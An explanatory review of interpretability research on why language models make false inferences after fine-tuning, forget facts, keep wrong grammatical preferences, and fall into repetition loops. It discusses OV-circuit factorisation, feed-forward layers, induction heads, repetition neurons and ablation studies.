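A prompt consists of a person *s* and a relation *r*, such as "speaks". If the head divides its attention equally between them, then apart from a constant factor the logit of an answer *a* is

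logit(*a*) = *W*(*a*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *r*)

where *W* is the matrix of the head's OV circuit. In one version of the model, the researchers trained *W* directly. In the other, they kept *W* as the product of an output matrix and a value matrix, as ordinary transformers do, and trained those two.

The two versions can represent the same functions. Multiplying two matrices gives a single matrix, and any single matrix can be factored into two if the inner dimension is large enough, which it was here. Both versions reached zero training loss, but only the split version filled in the 60 missing facts correctly.

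In the unsplit version, each entry of *W* links one person to one answer. No training statement favours one language over another for Raul, so his entries for all the languages stay equal. In the split version, each person and each answer has a vector, and an entry is the dot product of the two. Training on the statements about Marie moves the vectors for "Paris" and "French" towards hers, so they point in similar directions. When the model learns that Raul lives in Paris, his vector moves towards "Paris" and therefore also towards "French". The relation's vector determines whether the answer is a city or a language.

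### Why the split version fills in the gap

The mathematical explanation concerns the weights that gradient descent, the standard training method, approaches in the long run:

1. Once the model answers every training statement correctly, larger weights still lower the loss, because they push the probabilities closer to 1. The weights keep growing, so the question is which direction they grow in.
2. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a rival. Training tends towards the smallest weights that give every training statement a margin of at least 1, up to an overall scale. "Smallest" refers to the sum of the squares of the numbers being trained.
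3. In the unsplit version, those numbers are the entries of *W*. A nonzero entry that no training statement needs would only add to the sum, so it stays at zero.
4. In the split version, those numbers are the entries of the two factors. If each factor were a single number, the cheapest way to make a product of *w* would be to set both to the square root of |*w*|, at a cost of 2|*w*|. For matrices, the lowest cost is twice the nuclear norm of *W*, which is the sum of its singular values.
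5. The nuclear norm is smaller when the rows of a matrix are close to multiples of each other. Filling in an empty entry can therefore reduce it.

A group of four people is enough to show the effect. Their homes and languages can be written as a matrix with a row for "Paris", a row for "French", and a column for each person. The Paris row is (1, 1, 1, 1) because the model learns everyone's home. The French row is (1, *x*, *x*, *x*) because the model learns only Marie's language, and *x* is the value it fills in for the other three.

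| Value of *x* | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 6 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 |

The sum of squares is lowest when *x* is 0, and the nuclear norm is lowest when *x* is about 0.58. Setting *x* to 1 would make the two rows identical, but the larger entries would raise the nuclear norm by more than the match would reduce it.

The full problem has 20 groups and two relations, and Huang and colleagues solved it exactly. They proved that the margin on a filled-in fact is at least

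min(√(*m*<sub>train</sub> / *m*<sub>test</sub>), 1)

where *m*<sub>train</sub> is the number of people in each group whose second fact appears in training and *m*<sub>test</sub> is the number whose second fact doesn't. Here that is √(1/3), or about 0.58, against a margin of at least 1 on the training statements. With the four and 16 people per group in the large-model experiment, the formula would give 0.5. Even one person in 100 would give 0.10, and greedy decoding picks the filled-in answer whenever the margin is positive. In the unsplit version, the margin between the right language and any other is exactly zero, so the model can do no better than guess among the 20 possible answers.

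The "keep in bay" error came from the split between the QK and OV circuits, whereas the split here is inside the OV circuit, between its output and value matrices. This second split doesn't restrict what the model can represent, so lack of capacity can't explain the false inference. The split version could have left Raul's programming language blank, but training favours weights that fill it in, and making the model larger would not remove this bias.

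The proof covers only a model with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, and the result for the split version also assumes fixed attention weights. The theorem shows that training approaches a point that meets the conditions for a minimum, but the researchers only conjecture that it reaches the overall minimum. The trained weights in their experiments matched the predicted pattern. The researchers did not look for that pattern inside the five large models, so the only evidence for those models is that their behaviour fits the theory.

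### The order of the facts matters

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, removed some of these limits by analysing a small model with softmax attention that training can adjust. They also found that the inference depends on the order in which the model learns the facts:

- If it learns first that Marie and Raul live in Paris, and then that Marie speaks French, it infers that Raul speaks French.
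- If it learns first that Raul lives in Paris and that Marie speaks French, and only then that Marie lives in Paris, it learns all three statements but does not make the inference.

When the model learns that two people share a home, its internal vectors for them become nearly identical, so whatever it later learns about one carries over to the other. In the second order, the model learns Marie's language before her vector has become similar to Raul's. The same mathematics applies to Java as to French, so changing the order should also prevent the false inference about Java. A tester who knew which facts were in the training text, but not how the model stores them, would have little reason to expect this effect.

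Xu and colleagues proved these results for a model trained one layer at a time. Their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed qualitatively with the theory.

### When new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

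The model's errors about old facts are better explained by new names sharing internal representations with old ones than by new facts pushing out old ones for lack of capacity. To test the capacity explanation, the researchers taught the model facts about invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning that Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. With random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing even after a million new facts. A lack of capacity would have caused errors in both cases.

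The researchers prevented most of this damage by penalising the model when its outputs differed from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The result supports the view that such errors depend on what training rewards.

Another of their results makes it harder to apply the one-layer theory to large models. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the new facts and its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93%, whereas training only the feed-forward layers taught it 94% of the new facts and lowered its accuracy on the old ones to 78%. This model therefore seems to store new facts mainly in its feed-forward layers, which the theory leaves out. Feed-forward layers also apply two matrices in succession, so they may have a similar preference, but the proof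 doesn't cover them because there is a nonlinear function between the matrices.

Capacity probably does matter for other errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model with limited memory must give some false statements the same high confidence as true ones. Its experiments include training transformers with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters to recognise random strings. Random strings have no pattern to extend, so these models' errors have a different cause from the error "Raul codes in Java".

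Another explanation involves the QK circuit, which determines where a model attends. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proved that fine-tuning a one-layer transformer on poorly stored facts can shift its attention from the subject of a question to the words that indicate the question's type. Asked for someone's occupation, the model may then take the shortcut of answering "actor" whoever the person is. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the better-known half of the facts gave results 4% to 7% better than fine-tuning them on the lesser-known half. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) later linked hallucinations after fine-tuning to changes in how strongly models attend to people's names. Adding a few known facts late in training restored this attention and reduced the hallucinations.

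The wrong answers should help to distinguish these causes. If the model fills in facts from shared associations, it will assign different programming languages to people in Paris and people in Berlin, whereas if it ignores the subject, it will assign everyone the same popular one. Attention is unlikely to have been the main cause in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, because training the attention layers alone did little damage.

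### Crude associations in feed-forward layers

An earlier study, *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024), also connected feed-forward layers with crude answers. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to recall which token had followed a trigger token earlier in the text. In half the cases, a fixed filler token followed the trigger instead. The full model learned to produce the filler about half the time, as in its training data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model produced the token it was supposed to recall with a probability of about 0.98.

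They attribute this division of labour to the first steps of training. The filler is always the same, so a feed-forward layer gets a clear signal from a few examples. The number of examples attention needs for an equally clear signal grows with the vocabulary. By the time attention becomes useful, the feed-forward layer has already learned the filler.

The researchers found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B, an open language model. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. When they kept only the parts of some feed-forward weights with the largest singular values, "the" fell to 3% and "Spain" rose to 30%. Copies of the model saved during training show that it began to favour "the" after about ten steps, but took about 2,000 steps to start preferring the right name on a name-copying task like the one with Sara and Courtney.

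The crude association didn't cause a factual error in this example, since the full model went on to write "the north of Spain". A better test is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one worked example in the prompt, the same kind of simplification raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1%. With the standard eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%. So the removed weights also hold something useful, and giving more examples may be a better way to overcome the crude associations.

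Later work supports only part of this division. Results from Kaplan and colleagues support the claim that feed-forward layers store most new facts. But *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that memorised answers rely on the mechanisms a model uses to generalise. Ablating certain attention heads also harmed memorised answers more than it harmed reasoning, so memory isn't confined to the feed-forward layers.

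### Wrong preferences that appear early and persist

If a model learns crude associations first, some of them may cause errors that later training fails to correct. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for such errors in grammar. They trained a language model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words, saved copies during training, and tested each copy on BLiMP. This benchmark has 67 categories of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model should assign the higher probability to the grammatical one.

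In 24 categories, the model on average preferred the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. It preferred the grammatical sentences throughout in 34 categories, and in nine it switched from preferring the ungrammatical sentences to preferring the grammatical ones. No category changed in the opposite direction. The researchers argue that most of these preferences formed by about step 7,000 of 30,800.

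They propose that the model at first relies mostly on which words tend to follow each other. For example, the benchmark pairs the grammatical sentence "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". The mistake in the second sentence becomes clear only at the end, where "to" should be followed by a person. But "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English, so a model that looks only at neighbouring words will prefer the wrong sentence. The researchers suggest that this early preference then becomes hard to undo.

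They checked the idea by examining the categories by hand. Of the 24 persistent failures, they set aside five where the model barely distinguished the sentences and five with poorly matched test items. One of the poorly matched categories compares "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to", whose words are much more common. The explanation fitted 12 of the remaining 14 failures and all 30 of the usable categories that the model got right throughout.

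This is suggestive, but the researchers made these judgements after seeing the results and had not yet built a word-pair model to compare with OPT. They also note that one of the 24 failures eventually corrected itself. The study also does not show which component holds the wrong preferences, so the link to feed-forward layers remains a guess.

The small training set may partly explain the persistence. *CxMP* (2026) followed OLMo-2, an open model trained on far more text, and found that it handled roughly 80% of BLiMP's phenomena correctly by about 50 billion tokens of training. After that, its score rose by only one or two percentage points. It isn't known whether the remaining failures were there from the start.

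If the word-pair explanation is correct, researchers could use it to predict grammatical failures before training the model. But they would need only a table of word counts from the training text, and would not have to examine the model's weights.

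## Repetition loops: interventions inside trained models

Researchers can study a repetition loop by ablating a component just as the text starts to repeat and seeing whether the loop continues. Since 2024, several studies have found neurons and attention heads whose removal makes loops less common. It is harder to show that any of these components causes loops, and there is some evidence that the same repeated text can have more than one internal cause.

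### How each repeat makes the next one more likely

Suppose a model writes 40 tokens of text, then a ten-token sentence, and then begins the same sentence again. An induction head now has one earlier match to copy from. The third time through the sentence it has two, and the fourth time it has three. The same token follows every match, so a growing share of the head's attention supports that token.

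Suppose each match contributes 10 to the softmax total and every other token contributes 0.1. At the start of the second pass, the single match gets 10/15 of the attention, or 67%. Two matches together get 77% at the start of the third pass, and five get 85% at the start of the sixth. If full attention would add 6 to a token's logit, the boost grows from 4.0 on the second pass to 5.1 on the sixth, which roughly triples the token's odds.

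This would explain why a loop is hard to leave, but not why the model first repeated the sentence. Other components could produce the same rise in probability.

### Neurons that become more active during loops

A neuron here is one of the numbers in the enlarged vector inside a feed-forward layer. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active when text starts to repeat. They studied Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and a Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts containing loops and compared every neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the first repeat began with its average over the 30 tokens after. Only a few neurons showed a large increase. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the top four kept rising as the loop went on. The last layer had the most repetition neurons in every model,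 and there was a second cluster in the middle layers.

To test whether these neurons contribute to repetition or only respond to it, the researchers took 100 new texts in which each model had looped and set the neurons to zero from the point where the repetition began. Zeroing them prevented up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than zeroing random neurons. It barely affected perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The researchers did not test its effect on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

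They also tried the opposite intervention, adding 1 to the neurons' activations partway through texts that had not looped. This caused more loops than the same change to random neurons, which also caused many. In one text about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence, then began repeating sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying from earlier text.

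Hiraoka and Inui attributed roughly 30% of repetition loops to repetition neurons and left the other 70% unexplained. The 30% is better read as the share of loops that ablating these neurons can stop, because backup components may hide part of the neurons' contribution.

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes similar interventions on features, the patterns of activity that sparse autoencoders extract. Activating repetition features had a larger effect in GPT-2 small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. Deactivating them made a clear difference only when the text was already fairly repetitive.

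### The cost to in-context learning

Copying from earlier text is often useful, so an intervention that stops loops may also damage an ability the model needs. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) measured this damage in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten labelled examples, followed by a new item to label. In one task, sequences with a pattern, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo" and random sequences had the label "Bar".

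The researchers ablated either 250 repetition neurons from one part of the model or the 31 heads that behaved most like induction heads (3% of all heads). The table shows how much recall on the patterned items (the share the model labelled correctly) fell across five tasks, and the results of a separate test on 100 texts that had originally contained loops.

| Ablated components | Fall in recall on patterned items | Effect on loops |
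|---|---|---|
| Repetition neurons in middle layers | 2 to 7 points | Fewer loops |
| Repetition neurons in late layers | 38 to 68 points | Up to 40% fewer |
| Induction heads | 53 to 77 points | A sharp drop, but loops returned when the researchers removed more heads |

The falls in recall overstate the loss of ability. Ablating the induction heads improved the model's scores on items without a pattern by 3 to 38 points. A model that always answered "Bar" would get all of those items right and all the patterned ones wrong, so part of the change is a shift towards one answer. Translation gives a clearer measure. Ablating the late-layer neurons lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for similarity to a reference translation, by 4 to 12 points, while ablating the middle-layer neurons never lowered it by more than 1 point. Doan and colleagues therefore recommend targeting the middle-layer neurons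 to reduce loops.

They also propose that the two kinds of component form a chain, in which induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which promote the copied token. Their evidence is that ablating both did more damage than ablating either one, cutting recall by over 90% on three of the five tasks. But if everything passed through a single chain, breaking either link would already do the full damage. The extra loss suggests that the heads and neurons also contribute separately, or that each ablation left part of its link intact. A more direct test would be to ablate the heads and check whether the neurons become less active. The earlier study by Hiraoka and Inui gives the chain only partial support, because the two kinds of component were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B but showed no strong match in Pythia and Llama.

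Ablating random heads also reduced loops somewhat. This is expected, because a loop continues unchanged only if the model repeats the previous pass's token at every position. Suppose a loop is 25 tokens long and unrelated damage has a 2% chance of changing the model's choice at each position. The chance of at least one change in a single pass is then 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The model may fall back into a loop afterwards, but a count of loops that disappeared is hard to interpret without a comparison with random damage.

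Preventing strong induction heads from forming during training avoids the side effects of removing them later. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier match, about 32% of tokens. This model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. It did worse on most in-context tasks whose answers were in the prompt, but on tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the model trained normally.

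The ordinary model soon began repeating itself when it continued a text, and an AI judge rated 84% of its continuations as not fluent. The other model wrote more varied and natural text. This fits the view that copying sustains loops, but the researchers illustrated the difference with examples and did not report how often each model looped. Their training method also discourages copying by any component, so it doesn't target induction heads specifically.

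### Induction head toxicity

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made a stronger claim, that induction heads come to dominate the logits during a loop and leave the other heads almost no influence. They call this "toxicity" and measure it with a ratio:

size of the induction heads' contribution / (size of the induction heads' contribution + size of the other heads' contribution)

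When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to repeat a token 512 times, the ratio rose sharply as the model wrote, whereas it stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmark questions. When the ratio was 0.65 or higher, the model's probabilities also concentrated on a few tokens much more quickly.

Their remedy divides the output of each induction head by log(*t* + 2), where *t* is the number of tokens generated so far. This reduces a head to about 40% of its normal strength after 10 tokens and 16% after 512. The reduction depends only on output length, so it also weakens the heads in text that isn't repeating.

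The paper gives inconsistent results for this remedy. The main text reports that the adjusted model accurately followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, but a table gives a result of 118.9 for the same adjustment on the 512-repetition test. Perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. Wang and colleagues wrote that too strong an adjustment damaged in-context learning, but reported no in-context learning scores. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025 with the comment "Need to be refined".

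A more basic problem with the test is that copying is the right response when a user asks for 512 repetitions, and the mistake is failing to stop. A high ratio may therefore show that induction heads help the model follow the request, without showing that they sustain loops nobody asked for. The ratio also ignores whether heads raise or lower the repeating token's logit. If induction heads add 6 to that logit and other heads add 2, the ratio is 0.75, even though the other heads also support the loop.

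### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arise by themselves with loops that a prompt induces. They took 16,000 sentences from the Pile, the collection of text used to train the Pythia models, and cut each one to its first 50 characters. When Pythia-1.4B continued these fragments with greedy decoding, 82% of them led to loops. The researchers then produced each of these loops in two ways:

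- In the natural condition, the prompt was the fragment plus anything the model had written before the loop began.
- In the induced condition, the prompt was two copies of the text that the model had repeated.

For example, a fragment advertising a download of a Justice League film led the model to repeat a similar line about *Mortal Kombat: Legacy*. The induced prompt consisted of copies of the *Mortal Kombat* line. Because both prompts produce the same output, any internal differences must come from how the model produced it.

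The first difference was in confidence. In the natural condition, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start. In the induced condition, the probability began much lower and rose steeply once the text contained two copies. By the later cycles, the model was nearly certain in both conditions. Part of the early gap arises because the researchers chose natural prompts that had already led to the repeated text under greedy decoding, whereas nothing before the first copy in an induced prompt makes that copy likely.

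They then examined the attention heads. For each head, they trained a simple mapping from its output to logits and measured whether the head favoured the next token in the loop or the most likely token outside it. A positive score means the head favours the loop.

Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, promoted the loop in both conditions. A head in layer 8 reached about 0.15 in the natural condition but was negative in the induced one. A head in layer 10 reached a similar score in the induced condition but never exceeded 0.05 in the natural one. Many heads weakly promoted natural loops, and none suppressed them much. In induced loops, most heads scored near zero, a few strongly promoted the loop, and some suppressed it, with scores as low as −0.18. This suppression grew with each cycle.

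The two kinds of loop also responded differently to top-p sampling, where a higher threshold *p* allows more randomness. Induced loops usually kept the same wording even at high *p* when the prompt contained several copies of the repeated text. Natural loops changed more. In the film example, the induced prompt produced the same *Mortal Kombat* loop at *p* = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With the natural prompt, the model repeated a line about the Justice League film at 0.2 and did not loop at 0.6 or 1.

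A single copying mechanism does not easily explain these results, because it should involve the same heads whenever the model repeats the same text. Toxicity also explains them poorly, since many heads support natural loops and the opposition to induced loops grows over time.

The two mechanisms may still interact. In the natural condition, the shared heads in layers 4 and 9 contributed little at first, but their contribution rose abruptly at the second cycle, when the text contained two identical sequences, the same number as in an induced prompt. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts in some other way and activates the copying mechanism once there is enough repetition to copy. But the head in layer 4 became less active again in later cycles, so it is unlikely to sustain a long natural loop by itself.

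This evidence is observational, since the researchers didn't ablate any of the heads. The two prompts also contain different text, so a single mechanism might behave differently on each. Ablating the heads specific to each condition would be a stronger test. If there are two mechanisms, ablating the head in layer 8 should break more natural loops than induced ones, and ablating the head in layer 10 should do the opposite. It may be necessary to ablate several of the heads specific to natural loops at once, because the support for those loops is so widely spread.

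The distinction may also depend on the model. Pythia-70M relied on the same two heads in both conditions. Pythia-6.9B resembled the 1.4B model, but the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision and considered its results less reliable. Pythia may be unusual among model families. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had models repeatedly choose the most likely next token while seeing only the previous two tokens. Pythia models ended up repeating one token forever in 37% to 80% of runs, compared with at most 5% for GPT-Neo models trained on the same data.

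### Does a component that stops loops also cause them?

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to stop loops in the four Gemma 4 models by permanently editing a few weights. These models often loop when they write long factual lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, for example, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the rest.

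To choose the edits, the researchers ranked components by their effect on the probability of the repeated token, then tried editing the highest-ranked ones and kept the edits that worked best. They edited neurons in three models and disabled experts in the 26B model. Experts are feed-forward blocks that the model chooses between for each token. The researchers then tested the edits on new prompts and compared each with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. The table gives the number of loops in 96 outputs per model.

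| Model | Edited components | Loops before | Loops after | Fewer loops than with every random edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | Only with reasoning mode off |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | Only with reasoning mode on |

The result for E4B is the most convincing, because editing three of 430,080 neurons made a large difference that random edits didn't match. For the 26B model, there is no good evidence that the chosen experts have any special connection with loops. All the loops in this test came from four paraphrases of prompts used to choose the edits, so it is unclear how well the edits work on other tasks.

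A successful edit may not show what caused the loop. When the researchers repeated their ranking on other loops, the most important layer was never the one they had originally chosen. In E4B, neuron rankings for different loops on the same prompt were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. In E2B, ablation in layers 13 to 15 affected the repeated token most, but the best edits were in layers 10 and 12.

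E2B also shows that other components can take over. Setting its three most suspicious neurons to zero reduced loops from 13 to 4 on the original prompts, and the remaining loops repeated various constellations. Reversing the sign of a single neuron removed all 13. On new prompts, the same edit stopped five of six loops but started three others, leaving four.

The edits lowered no score by more than 1 percentage point on the five standard benchmarks used during development. However, the final two-neuron edit made E2B's lists less complete, reducing the share of correct items from 80% to 70%. In longer outputs, the two largest models often tried endlessly to correct themselves instead of repeating the same text exactly. The edits had suppressed the exact repetition, but the models still lacked the facts they needed to finish the list.

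Training can stop repetition loops without anyone locating the mechanism that causes them. In a test of Qwen3.5-4B on 400 prompts, editing 100 neurons reduced the number of loops from 74 to 42, while training the model to prefer other tokens where loops begin reduced it to zero. The training result provides little evidence about which components caused the loops. A drop after an edit also provides little evidence unless the edit reduces loops more than random changes do and works on other loops.

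Hiraoka and Inui have the best evidence that particular neurons promote loops, since switching them off reduced repetition and switching them on increased it. But they switched the neurons on by adding 1 to their activations, and doing this to many neurons may put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. They also switched the neurons off only after the text had started to repeat, so that experiment tested only what sustains a loop.

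### Knowing in advance which prompts will loop

None of these intervention studies used its mechanism to predict which untried prompts would loop. Hiraoka and Inui, Doan and colleagues, and Mahaut and Franzon all began with texts that had already looped, and Wang and colleagues explicitly asked for repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues used new prompts, but to check whether their edits worked. They could have measured the activity of the selected neurons on many new prompts, ranked the prompts by risk of looping, and compared this ranking with one based on the type of task.

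Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, came closer to predicting loops by monitoring models as they reasoned. A classifier that read the models' internal vectors detected 64% to 76% of loops of repeated whole statements in advance, on average at least 36 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of outputs without loops. The classifier needs a partly written answer, so it can't rank prompts before the model starts. The researchers also found that words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent before these loops, so counting them in the output might provide a similar warning.

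## Repetition loops: comparisons across training data and models

Training produces the heads and neurons that sustain a loop, so a full explanation has to cover the training data and why some models loop far more than others. Researchers have studied this by changing how models are trained and by comparing models of different sizes and families.

### Words that draw the text back

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation that doesn't involve attention heads. They start with a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. Under greedy decoding, each word in such a model always has the same successor. Because the vocabulary is finite, the text must eventually reuse a word unless it ends first, and from there it repeats the same sequence forever.

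With random sampling, the risk of repetition depends on how likely the text is to return to the same word. Fu and colleagues calculate a word's inflow by adding up the probabilities that each other word will lead to it. If "of", "in" and "on" are each followed by "the" half the time, those three words alone give "the" an inflow of 1.5. Human languages have many high-inflow words, so the researchers concluded that language itself causes the problem.

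To test this, they merged pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which lowers the inflow of "in". They then compared two language models trained on Wikipedia articles, one with merged pairs and one without, using sampling settings that made their text about equally predictable. In the ordinary model's text, 25% of words had already appeared shortly before, compared with 18% for the model with merged pairs.

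The theory applies to transformers only if their probabilities differ from those of the one-word model by small random amounts that average to zero. In a loop the differences are systematic, because the repeated token becomes more probable with each repetition. The one-word model's probabilities depend only on the previous word, so repetition cannot change them. The theory therefore better explains why text returns to common words than why it gets stuck in a loop.

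Two later tests also count against inflow as the specific cause. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, merged only the high-inflow pairs that occurred more than once in the same passage. This reduced repetition almost as much as merging all high-inflow pairs, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs increased repetition. For each of 13 models, Vera Zúñiga examined the token that the model most often ended up on in his two-token test. In 12 of them, this token was in the top tenth for inflow, but in only one did its inflow stand out among tokens of similar frequency.

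### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation: models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. They sorted each of five datasets by how often word pairs recurred within a passage, divided it into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. The models amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

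Sorting text in this way may also sort it by subject and style, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They trained on the full datasets but hid each repeated phrase from attention with a probability of 60%, so the model often had to predict the next word without access to an earlier copy. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. The table shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were repeats when the models continued a text with greedy decoding.

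| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 32.6 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| FreeLaw | 42.2 | 27.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenWebText2 | 67.9 | 52.3 | 11.1 | 0.6 |

This is strong evidence that learning from repeated phrases contributes to loops. But the experiment restricted how attention could use the training text without changing the text itself, so it supports the copying explanation as much as the data explanation. It resembles the later experiment by Şahin and colleagues, which weakened induction heads by excluding predictable copies from the loss.

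Hiding the repeats also made the models worse at predicting real text, with perplexity on Wikitext-103 rising from 22.0 to 28.3. Li and colleagues found a likely reason by hiding earlier occurrences of a phrase from a normally trained GPT-2. The probability of words tied to the text's subject fell noticeably, while that of grammatical words and stock phrases barely changed. Using earlier occurrences helps the model predict what a passage is about, so training rewards it.

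Training data also affected repetition in a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Before further training, 48% of the word pairs in its output were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced this to 15%. Fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which repeats itself about twice as much as Alpaca, raised it to 54%, so the instruction format alone evidently did not reduce repetition. In Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters but remained high even at 66 billion.

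### Two model families trained on the same text

Training text alone does not determine how often a model gets stuck on one token. Pythia and GPT-Neo were both trained on the Pile, yet in Vera Zúñiga's census of 17 models, Pythia got stuck far more often than GPT-Neo. Size does not explain the difference, since the 160-million-parameter Pythia got stuck in 43% of runs and the similarly sized 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo in 5%.

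Vera Zúñiga noticed that every Pythia model and the two larger GPT-Neo models most often arrived at the same token, a line break. In Pythia, a line break led to another line break, while in GPT-Neo it led to a different token. He suggests that the training text determines where a model's output tends to go, and that something in the weights determines whether it stays there.

This is thin evidence about ordinary loops, because each model saw only two tokens at a time, starting from a random pair. In a companion study of six models, the effect disappeared in four once they could see 16 tokens. The comparison is also observational, and the two model families differ in their tokenisers and training schedules as well as their architecture, so it can't identify the cause. A single independent researcher did the work, and he states most of these limits himself.

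A Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed got stuck in loops almost as often as the original, in 43% of runs against 46%. But the smaller dataset ran out before training ended, so the model was trained on much of the text twice, which put back some of the repetition.

### Loops in reasoning models

Better training data had made loops rare in many chat models by the time reasoning models appeared. But many reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, loop badly. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as a loop if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

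With greedy decoding, the smallest of three Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped in 76% of its responses, the middle one in 49% and the largest in 37%. QwQ-32B looped in 4% of responses, while two smaller student models trained to imitate its answers, OpenThinker3-7B and OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 10% and 30%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the excess must come from errors in what the student learned.

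Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at hard problems and 13% of attempts at easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it. This happened more on easy problems because the models solved more of those.

Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant overall link between looping and model size. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logic puzzles. They distinguished numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. No problem requires more than 500 digits, so a correct recurring decimal doesn't count as a numerical loop. The results are clearer when the two kinds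 of loop are separated, as in the table, which shows the percentage of problems that ended in each.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning mode | 5.0 | 0.3 |
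| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning mode | 4.4 | 0.3 |

Pipis and colleagues found that in both open model families, statement loops became less common as model size increased. Numerical loops did not decline with size, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, with rates below 3% in all the base and ordinary chat models. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, probably because long calculations produce repetitive digits even when the model is working correctly.

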